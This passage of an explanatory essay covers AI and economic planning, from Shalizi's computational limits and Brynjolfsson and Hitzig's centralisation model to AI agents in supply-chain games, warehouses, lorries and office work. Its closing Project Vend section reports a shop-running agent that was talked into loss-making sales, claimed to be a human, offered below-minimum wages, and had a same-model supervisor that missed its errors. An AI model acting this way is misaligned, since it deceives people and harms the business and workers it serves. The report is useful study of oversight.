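The obvious shortcuts do not help much. Accepting a rougher answer saves little, because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error. Computing the prices alone, and leaving firms to respond to them, is as hard as computing the plan. Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however little it carries, so costs no longer rise in proportion to output, and no general method solves such problems efficiently. Planners could split the economy into parts and optimise each separately, but labour and other shared resources link the parts. Shalizi observes that a processor that ignores most of those links and deals with other processors through prices and quantities closely resembles a firm.

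In *Towards a New Socialism* and other work, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and colleagues argued that planning is computationally feasible. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that Cockshott's fast method solves an easier problem. In the haulier's case, the method would take 20 loads of furniture and 60 of groceries as given and add up the hours they need. The hard part is choosing those numbers and choosing among the different ways of making each product.

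The thousand-year estimate is now old, and faster hardware and better algorithms could shorten it. Shalizi thought that hardware might reach the one-second speed in about a decade. If speeds doubled every 18 months from 2022 to 2050, the thousand-year plan would take about a day. But a plan also needs dates, since food spoils and parts have to arrive in order. Planning week by week for a year multiplies the variables by 52 and the work by about a million, which brings the time back up to some 2,400 years. The formula is a guarantee for the worst case, so real plans might be quicker to solve. AI could also help by finding better algorithms. Known theory suggests that the work must grow at least as fast as n, the number of variables, and a method that reached that limit would finish the 12-billion-variable plan in about 17 minutes. Shalizi saw no reason in 2012 to think that such a method exists,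 but described the difficulty in the follow-up as one of scale, not principle.

### True numbers and a goal

A faster computer does not help if the numbers are false. Suppose the haulier's depot manager has 100 lorry-hours but reports 90. The best plan for 90 hours is now 10 loads of furniture and 70 of groceries, worth 170. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't reveal the missing 10 hours, so the manager can meet the target easily and keep them in reserve. Soviet managers had good reasons to do this. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, describes demotions and ruined careers for those who fell short, and promotions and bonuses for those who beat the plan. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to the planner.

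AI can make some lies harder. Trackers show where lorries are, cameras count stock, and a language model can compare thousands of reports with invoices and maintenance logs. These checks would probably catch a manager who hides ten lorry-hours every day. AI is less useful for checking claims about what could happen, such as how fast a factory could run if the staff wanted it to. The manager can also use AI to write more convincing reports.

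Choosing what the plan should maximise is a different kind of problem. A firm can maximise profit, but Shalizi points out that a whole economy cannot, because profit is a claim on goods that others produce, and it makes no sense for an economy to pile up claims on itself. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who pioneered linear programming, avoided the question by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, such as three nappies for every towel, and maximising the number of such bundles. Somebody still has to choose the proportions. Voters could choose between summaries of rival plans, but officials would then fill in millions of details that also favour some people over others. Crude targets can also reward bad work. In Slate Star Codex's example, a factory that planners judge by the number of items it makes does better with ten million defective ones than with 9,999,999 excellent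 ones.

More capable AI would help least with setting the objective. It could estimate what each person wants, perhaps better than any survey, but data cannot settle how much one person's wants should count against another's. Markets also make this choice. They weight wants by how much money people can spend on them, which Shalizi considers a bad set of values wherever incomes are very unequal. In the terms used earlier, setting the objective is part of choosing goals, while computation and information affect who can allocate resources.

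### OGAS and Cybersyn

Two governments took up the idea of computerised planning during the Cold War. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network, later known as OGAS, to the Soviet authorities in 1962. The project worried the US government enough that the CIA set up a task force. The network would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money. Glushkov promised it would pay for itself several times over, but the Soviet authorities did not believe him and never built it.

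Chile's socialist government got further with Cybersyn, a project that used telex machines to exchange information with factories. The British management theorist Stafford Beer designed it, and work began in 1971. The military coup of 1973 ended it. Neither project is much evidence about whether a computer can plan an economy, because cost stopped one and a coup stopped the other.

Sceptics also point to the history of attempts to control the economy. *Markets and Machines* (Boettke and Giguère, 2026) describes AI as the latest in a line of tools that were each supposed to do this, including wartime planning, scientific management and cybernetics. That history is a reason to doubt new claims about AI, but AI can read contracts and talk to suppliers, which none of the earlier tools could do.

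### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case for centralisation

The most detailed recent argument that AI changes the debate is *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig. They ask what happens to the control of firms once AI can do all the thinking that people can do. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, but not a single planner for the whole economy.

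Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. All three put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and they try harder if they can expect a larger share of the gain. Ownership affects that share. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. If the managers own them, each can carry on alone when negotiations fail, and effort is then worth a fraction α of what it would be worth with headquarters' help. The parties split the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. Working with headquarters gets a weight of 1/6 in a manager's reward and working alone a weight of 1/2. Central ownership therefore gives managers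 the stronger incentive when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it is the owner, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60%.

The model represents Hayek's argument as an assumption that only the manager can hold the local knowledge. The café is then useless without its manager, so headquarters gains nothing by owning it, and local ownership is better however large λ is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that this assumption fails once AI turns local knowledge into data that a company can copy. Walmart's headquarters, with sales data from every till, may now know more about a town's taste in ice cream than the local shopkeeper does.

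AI also raises the amount that headquarters can handle. With N similar managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their businesses at once, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters needs λ above 12 if it can keep track of 10 cafés, but only above about 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100.

The paper's evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, according to other studies. The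 two company histories fit the theory well because they show decisions moving to the centre. The market shares are weaker evidence, since a large chain can leave many decisions to its branches, and mergers can concentrate an industry without any new technology. The most direct test would be whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise their decisions, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list as future work.

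### Replies

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise power but argues that it could equally decentralise it. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while much of what a franchise's branches do is already in a manual. If AI can copy headquarters' knowledge as well as the branches', a café owner may no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility, but expect coordination to favour the centre wherever the parts of a business depend heavily on each other.

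Much then depends on who gets the AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Both sides cite the prediction that one person will run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as a sign of concentration, because one person would control so much, while Goldfarb sees it as an example of an individual who no longer needs a corporation. Both interpretations could be true of the same company, so counting such companies will not settle the disagreement.

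The Cosmos Institute, which supports philosophically minded technologists, objects in an essay that AI cannot collect all the relevant knowledge. For example, a bank manager senses that something is wrong with a borrower from posture, rhythm of speech and past meetings. A system trained on records of such meetings learns only from what somebody chose to record. The institute concedes that people once said similar things about driving, which AI has since learned, but considers social judgement fundamentally different. Relying on that distinction is risky, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

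Its other objection is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a commercial risk, which applies however much an AI can perceive. Sony's surveys found no demand for a cassette player that could not record, and its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. Before the launch, a planner would have found no demand in the data. A planner could run experiments, but it would have to keep funding ideas it expected to fail. Independent companies often fund ideas that others expect to fail, because they disagree with each other and risk their own money.

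The AI company Thinking Machines also sides with Hayek. In a *Wall Street Journal* passage that DBx (2026) quotes, it wrote that central planning fails because useful knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, and that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty. But even if these objections rule out a complete plan, society could become far more centralised than it is today without having a central planner, as a reader commented under the Cosmos Institute essay.

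### One planner or many agents

Hayek described competition as planning by many separate persons, while his opponents wanted one authority to plan for everybody. Those separate planners could also be AI agents. An agent running one warehouse toward a goal set by its owner can track its own stock, learn that a supplier is late and buy less tin when the price rises. No computer has to plan the whole economy, and no depot has to report honestly to a ministry. Most of the case against central planning therefore does not apply to an economy of many AI agents trading with each other. The main exception is the claim that only people can have certain kinds of knowledge. If that is true, a local agent would lack that knowledge just as a central planner would.

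Trading also needs less computation. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which pairs of traders come close to a set of equilibrium prices, and the time this takes grows as n². An economy a thousand times larger then takes a million times as long, rather than 30 billion times. But the outcome depends on who happens to trade with whom, and in what order. Agents can also coordinate badly, as they have in supply-chain experiments.

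An economy run by AI might not stay divided in this way. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give two reasons it could stay divided. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program next to the exchange can beat a cleverer one far away. Also, no contract between machines can cover every contingency, so agents on the spot need some freedom to act. But they also cite tests in which one strong agent did better than a team of agents. A mixture seems more likely than either extreme, and would resemble the present economy, where most people work inside firms that plan internally and trade with each other. Shalizi expects firms to be able to plan more as computing power grows.

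A central planner and a market of AI agents pose different problems for human control. A central planner has one objective, which citizens could in principle read and dispute, but whoever sets it has enormous power. In a market of agents, each owner can change their own agents' goals, but nobody sets the goal of the whole market, so it could stop serving people even if every agent followed its instructions.

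## AI in supply chains, warehouses and transport

Supply chains already resemble the economy of many separate planners that Hayek described. A shop, a wholesaler and a factory each decide what to buy, usually without seeing one another's records. Running a supply chain involves five kinds of decision: forecasting sales, choosing how much to order, choosing where to keep stock, planning routes for people and vehicles, and handling exceptions such as a closed canal or a failing supplier. Software was making many of these decisions before language models existed, but people still handled most exceptions.

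### Ordering rules and what language models add

The standard ordering rules are decades old. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), a public set of tests for stock-control methods, includes rules that date from 1951 and 1960. One common rule, base stock, tops up the stock every week to a fixed target:

S = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is average weekly sales, L is the number of weeks a delivery takes, and σ is the standard deviation of weekly sales. The factor z is larger when running out costs more than holding stock. If a shop sells 100 units a week on average, with σ = 20, L = 4 and z = 1.5, the target is 460 units on the shelf or on order. Of these, 400 cover expected sales and 60 are a safety margin.

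Other conventional programs search through many possible plans for a cheap one. Route planners do this for the sequence of a lorry's stops, and a simulator from MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics (MIT CTL) and Mecalux, which sells warehouse systems, does it for restocking plans across a network of warehouses. Programs could also learn by trial and error how much stock to order. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017) describes one that ordered almost optimally when the other firms in a simulated supply chain followed a base-stock rule, and did much better than that rule when the other firms ordered as people do.

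Older inventory rules struggle when demand shifts or shipments go missing. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms therefore usually have software recommend an order, which a human expert accepts or changes. The paper tested whether a language model could supply some of the expert's judgement, using 1,320 simulated cases, 600 of which drew on real sales data. A conventional rule scored 0.445 (higher is better), Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494, and a combination in which the model could override the rule's recommendation scored 0.538. The model was better at detecting lost shipments and sudden changes in demand, and could use general knowledge, such as the fact that swimwear is seasonal. However, it sometimes treated random noise as a trend, and the rule was better at the calculations that long delivery times require.

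People still improved the results. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, those who made the final decision after reading the model's advice averaged 0.534, against 0.482 for the same system without people. When participants could give only general guidance every four periods, the average was 0.464, no better than the system on its own. Checking every order worked better than giving occasional guidance, but a firm with 100,000 products could not give each order that much attention.

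### The Beer Game experiment

Baek and colleagues tested one buyer at a time. To study how AI agents affect each other, researchers have used the Beer Game, a classroom simulation that MIT developed in the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, the first three choose how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up the chain, and the factory chooses how many to brew. The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer knows how much customers are buying.

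Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave each of the four roles to a separate AI agent. In the retailer's instructions, an order takes one week to reach the wholesaler, and the beer arrives two weeks after the wholesaler ships it. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs 1.00. In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight after that.

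That single change is enough to disrupt most human teams. The retailer runs short while waiting for deliveries and orders extra. The wholesaler takes the larger order as a sign of growing demand and orders still more, and so on up to the factory. When the beer finally arrives, everyone has too much of it. Small changes in customer demand grow into large swings further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

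Long and colleagues ran each of their AI set-ups 30 times and compared the average costs with those of 12 teams of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 students in all. They left out one team because its cost of 208,920 would have dominated the average. The table shows the results for 20-week games. "With help" means the agents also received the current customer demand and had a spending limit.

| Players | Average cost | Compared with student average |
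|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 3,207 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | 266% higher |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 121% higher |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 33% lower |
| GPT-5 mini, with help | 1,596 | 50% lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with help | 1,063 | 67% lower |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 77% lower |
| Qwen-3 4B, with help | 652 | 80% lower |

Older models did badly, and some could not play at all. Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. The best model was a small Qwen model, but the paper is inconsistent about which one: Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the detailed results.

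The 80% figure overstates the agents' advantage over people, because a few disastrous student games raised the average cost. The median student team's cost was 1,735, and the best team's was 695.5. The best AI set-up's cost was 62% below the median team's but only 6% below the best team's. GPT-5 mini without help beat the student average, but seven of the eleven remaining teams did better.

Extra information had mixed effects. Giving agents the current customer demand cut costs for every model that received it, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but newer models did worse with this addition than with the current figure alone. Costs also changed with the wording of the instructions, which a manager could easily alter without expecting it to matter. Asking agents to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and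 holding costs" instead of total costs reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. Long and colleagues call the effect on advanced models negligible, but in their results the Qwen agents' average cost rose from 728 to 1,236.

### Agent bullwhip

The same agents could also do well in one game and badly in the next. Over 30 games of 25 weeks each, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in the worst game. Qwen's costs averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847. Customer demand and the instructions were the same in every game, so the differences came from the agents.

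Long and colleagues found that these inconsistencies grew from the retailer to the factory and from early weeks to later ones, and called this growth "agent bullwhip". It appears when one compares the same week across repeated games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect appears across different weeks of a single game.

For example, suppose customers buy eight cases in a given week in all four runs of a game. The retailer orders eight cases in two runs, seven in another and nine in the last. For every extra case ordered from it, each agent further up the chain orders two more, one to pass on and one to rebuild its stock, and it orders two fewer for every case short. Each stage therefore doubles the previous stage's departure from eight.

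| Stage | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Wholesaler | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Distributor | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Factory | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 32 |

The average order is correct at every stage, so a firm that looked only at averages would miss that the factory stands idle in one run and makes twice what customers want in another. The variance of orders at the factory is 64 times that at the retailer.

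In this example, only the retailer behaves inconsistently. Long and colleagues also analysed a chain in which every agent adds some randomness of its own. In their simplified model, each stage multiplies the variance that reaches it by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ),

where λ is the weight that an agent's forecast gives to the latest order, and θ is the number of weeks of forecast demand that it tries to keep in stock or on order. Even with a cautious forecast (λ = 0.1) and three weeks of cover (θ = 3), Γ is about 1.7. If all four agents are equally erratic, the factory's variance is then at least ten times the retailer's. The model allows negative orders, which real firms cannot place, so the exact multiple matters less than the fact that it grows with each stage.

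Long and colleagues confirmed the effect by holding customer demand at four cases a week for a whole game. Orders still varied from run to run, most of all at the upper end of the chain. They then had each agent make the same decision 10 or 100 times and use the most common answer. This did not help, because voting removes random errors and the agents had systematic faults, such as overreacting to shortages and failing to count beer already on its way.

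Limits on spending worked better. A cap of twice total customer demand cut Qwen's average cost in the 25-week game by 22% and its worst result by 45%. In the 20-week game, a budget cut costs by only 3% for Qwen, but by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The cap has to suit the market, since one that is too tight would also stop an agent from responding to a real surge in demand.

Further training had the largest effect. Long and colleagues had the Qwen agents play groups of simulated games with random demand, and trained them to favor decisions that led to lower costs than the same role incurred in the group's other games. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the worst result from 2,847 to 1,353. This worked when all four roles trained one shared model, but when each role trained a separate model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

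That failure matters in practice because the stages of a supply chain often belong to different companies. These companies may not want to pool their cost records to train a shared model, especially with a supplier who could use the records in the next price negotiation.

### How far the results carry over

The game leaves out much of what makes supply chains hard to run. It has one product, one supplier for each buyer, one change in demand and no price negotiations, and nobody goes bankrupt or lies about a delivery date. A model may also have learned about the game from its training text, since business schools have used it for decades. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues noted in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier report on the experiment, that newer models often used the standard rule of topping up stock to a target. The rule is sensible, but using it could reflect knowledge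 of a textbook answer more than an ability to handle an unfamiliar market. Using students is a smaller weakness, because earlier studies found that students and professional managers get similar results.

Another test seems to contradict the experiment. Happily Labs (2026) compared four AI teams with two human teams in *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*. After 32 weeks, the AI teams' average cost was 4,709, 2.6 times the human teams' average of 1,814. One AI factory ordered 80 cases in a week when customers wanted eight. The agents used a small, fast model and kept no memory of their strategy from week to week, while some of the people had played before. The test was also a single session. Happily sells software for improving communication within companies, so the conclusion that agents need better communication suits its business.

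Much of the contradiction between the two tests seems to come from differences in the skill of the human players rather than the AI. Happily Labs charged players twice as much for stock and shortages as Long and colleagues did. Halving its figures gives costs of about 2,350 for the AI teams and 910 for the people. The losing AI teams therefore had lower costs over 32 weeks than the average Georgia Tech team had over 20, while Happily's human players had lower costs than any student team had over 25. The comparison is rough, since delays and starting stocks may have differed. Both tests found that swings in orders grew larger further up the supply chain. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found the same pattern, known as the bullwhip effect, and short-sighted decisions by AI agents contributed to it, although the agents were steadier than people.

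Disruptions are a harder test than a single rise in demand. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four AI models manage orders for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. Ports became congested, a canal closed and suppliers got into trouble, but the models had to infer this from noisy signs such as waiting times for ships. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15, and every missed sale cost $20. Deb and Krishnan scored the models on a scale where 0 matches a base-stock rule that doesn't use the warning signs and 1 matches a statistical program using them correctly.

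All four models identified between 84% and 88% of the problems, typically within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, and two did worse than the simple rule that ignored the signs. Sometimes they ordered too little, too late, and at other times they paid more for protection than the threatened stock was worth. The reference program had an advantage because it had the exact probabilities of each problem, while the models had only a verbal description. That doesn't explain why two of them lost to the simple rule, which had even less information. A manager who reads such an agent's accurate diagnoses might trust its orders too much.

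### Warehouses

Amazon, the largest operator of warehouse robots, passed one million robots in June 2025. It had about 1.58 million employees at the end of that year, though IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) notes that this includes staff who work outside warehouses. Most of the machines are low platforms that carry whole shelving units, not humanoid robots, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026). A platform brings the shelf to a worker, who takes out the item, scans it and puts it in the right place. A group of AI models called DeepFleet directs the robots' traffic, and Amazon says DeepFleet has cut their travel time by 10%.

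Picking up varied objects is still difficult for robots. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms this year. Vulcan, its first arm with a sense of touch, works at sites in Spokane and Hamburg, and Amazon does not plan to expand its use until 2027. People also repair the machines. Amazon says its most advanced sites need 30% more reliability, maintenance and engineering staff, according to *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026). The same article describes leaked internal estimates that automation could let the company avoid hiring 600,000 people in the United States by 2033. Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era* reports Amazon's reply that the documents were one team's ideas taken out of context.

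Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied Amazon warehouses, partly using records from 2016 to 2019, and found 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones at robotic sites. They found evidence that a faster pace of work contributed to the minor injuries. When software sends shelves to a worker without a break, it strongly influences how fast that person works.

For a survey from November 2026, MIT's Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab and Mecalux questioned nearly 2,000 supply-chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries. MH&L News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies* reports that 57% of companies expect AI to make or carry out more than a quarter of their operational warehouse decisions on its own by 2028. This forecast comes partly from a vendor that would gain from it, and Mecalux also gave the lab its seed funding, according to MIT CTL's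 *MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics Launches Lab Supported by Mecalux*. The sample may also lean towards enthusiasts, since 56% reported that AI agents were already in large-scale use or fully integrated.

The answers about what agents can decide now are more informative than the forecast. Respondents said that agents decide without approval in 51% of uses for stock movements and 42% for data corrections, but only 22% for promises to customers and 12% for financial decisions. Most often, people are on the loop, meaning that they monitor the agents and can intervene. Companies seem to hand over the decisions that are easiest to reverse. If the forecast for 2028 is right, AI could make more than a quarter of a warehouse's decisions while people still make most of those that commit money.

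There is less evidence of benefits than of adoption. About three-quarters of the applications had been at their present stage for less than a year, and companies had measured and documented significant gains from only 36% of the uses of agents. Effects on employment were small, with 11% of organisations reporting fewer staff because of AI and 9% reporting more.

### Driverless lorries and ports

Driverless lorries are at a much earlier stage. Aurora, an American company, began running them in Texas in April 2025 and had covered just over 100,000 driverless miles by that October. An observer still rode along then at a partner's request, and the company aimed to have hundreds of driverless lorries by the end of 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. The German investor page *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026) reports that the company had built just over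 20 by early December 2026. Late parts and quality checks had slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

Aurora aims to have 30,000 lorries by 2030. To reach that by the end of the year, it would have to add an average of about 144 a week, seven times the 20 a week it planned to build from December 2026. Its near-term work is also narrow. Aurora says one customer, Value Truck, will use the lorries between Dallas and Laredo and between Fort Worth and Phoenix, while Value Truck's drivers concentrate on local freight. Long motorway routes suit a machine that needs no rest breaks, whereas local deliveries involve awkward yards, missing paperwork and badly parked vehicles.

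In 1993, a terminal in Rotterdam began moving containers with driverless vehicles on ground closed to pedestrians and private cars. More than thirty years later, most of the world's container terminals still rely on human drivers and crane operators. This suggests that proving a machine works is only an early step towards its general use.

### Why physical systems change more slowly

A company can copy a new program to all its computers in a day, but it replaces vehicles and buildings as they wear out. Suppose a fleet replaces a tenth of its lorries every year. Even if every new lorry from 2030 were driverless, half the fleet would still have drivers in 2035. A crane that a port buys in 2030 and keeps for 25 years would still be in use in 2050. Owners can scrap equipment early, but this makes financial sense only if the savings cover its remaining value.

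Each site also needs its own installation. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 40% of respondents said connecting to older software was the main obstacle to expanding generative AI. A warehouse that adds robots may need new shelving, flat floors and a larger electricity supply, which the local grid operator may take years to provide. Supply-chain managers also report barriers such as the cost of automation, unclear uses and a shortage of skilled staff, according to MHI and Deloitte (2026), a trade body and a consultancy that both have an interest in such investment. Humanoid robots could avoid some of the rebuilding because they could use the same aisles and tools as people. They would still need hands that can cope with varied objects, which is hard even for an arm that stays in one place, as Amazon's slow expansion of Vulcan shows.

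Rare events are a problem for driverless lorries because a crash cannot be undone. Aurora says that bad weather restricted its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, and that its later software can handle rain, fog and heavy wind. Bad weather is common enough to practise in, but fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes far more driving. To show with 95% confidence that its lorries have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without one. A thousand lorries that each drove 200,000 miles a year would take 18 months to do this, while 20 lorries would take 75 years. A company therefore needs a large fleet to prove its safety, but regulators and customers may want the proof before they accept a large fleet. Simulation provides some of the missing evidence, and Aurora ran more than four million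 tests before one software release, but engineers can only simulate events that they have thought of or their software has generated.

Safety rules written for human drivers can delay the use of driverless lorries, even ones that drive well. American rules require the driver of a stopped lorry to set out warning triangles on the road. Aurora's lorries have nobody to do this, so the company needed a five-year federal exemption to use warning lights on the cab instead.

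None of these delays lasts until 2050 by itself. An operator that replaces its lorries every ten years can do so twice in twenty-four years, and developers need to complete a safety case only once for each design. But the delays do affect which decisions people hand over first. An agent that chooses suppliers or sets delivery routes needs no new vehicles, so software could be directing most of the people in a supply chain well before machines replace them.

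## AI in computing, company management and government offices

AI agents in computing and office work are limited by the quality of their decisions and the permissions people give them. They don't depend on physical equipment such as cranes and lorries, which slows automation in other sectors.

### Sharing out computing time

A data centre runs many programs, or jobs, on thousands of machines, and a scheduler decides which machine runs which job. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 cores and 8 gigabytes free, and another has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free. On the first machine, the job would use up all the free memory and leave 6 cores idle, since no other job can run without memory. The second machine would still have room for three more jobs like it.

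Software was assigning computing jobs to machines long before language models existed, because the decisions come too fast for people. AI can now write the rules this software follows. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for matching jobs to machines, tested the rule on a simulation of past workloads, and then deployed it in its data centres. The company reported that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

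AlphaEvolve produced the scheduling rule, which is a few lines of code. Google's engineers liked it partly because they could read it and predict what it would do. People approved the rule, and ordinary software, rather than AlphaEvolve, uses it to do the scheduling.

Agents have since moved into the daily work of operating software. Changing a program typically involves writing the code, testing it, reviewing it, sending it to a few servers, and watching for errors before sending it to the rest. An agent can take on any of these steps, including deciding whether to undo the change, but its success varies a good deal. In the OpenAI figures given earlier, agents did far better at monitoring a model's training than at writing the code that serves models to users. A company could sensibly let an agent monitor its servers while people still approve code changes.

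### Choosing which experiments to run

Deciding which jobs deserve computing time at all is a harder allocation problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The model being tested had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, to reach the best score it could. It described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Because of this split, programming skill could not make up for a poor choice of experiments.

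Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task with the same budget and the same coding agent, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

M = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Here s is the worse of the two final scores, and C is the chip time each side used to reach it. The side with that score counts as having used its whole budget. If the expert has a 40-hour budget and finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, M is 40/20, or 2.

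Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final result has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of speeding up. Recent progress has therefore been mostly in producing good results more cheaply.

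The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The experts and the models differed less in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either.

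Each task came with a quick and reliable score, which a manager dividing up a budget seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The experts always had the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them on equal terms.

There was also no competition for the chip. In a real data centre, several teams would want it, and someone would have to decide whose project matters most. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing that decision by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among people was 77%. The test measures agreement with the researchers, not whether the model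 can predict which project would succeed, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also lose marks. Even so, the two results together suggest that models are better at spending a research budget than at deciding which research it should fund.

### Agents in charge of a shop

Even a small shop involves all four kinds of control. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had an agent called Claudius run one in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which made Claudius the owner of a vending machine, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

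Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which the business opened branches in New York and London and mostly stopped having weeks that lost money. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Earlier, it had just promised a low price and fast delivery.

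Adding a manager helped much less. A second agent, named Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. This is a problem for any company that plans to have AI supervise AI, because a supervisor that runs on the same model as the worker will tend to miss the same mistakes.

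People had to intervene in the business several times. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee was now the company's chief executive, based on an unsupported claim about a staff vote. Anthropic had deliberately given Claudius no way to pay for anything, so a person saw every purchase before it happened. People also delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

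Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in their own newsroom, with worse results. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

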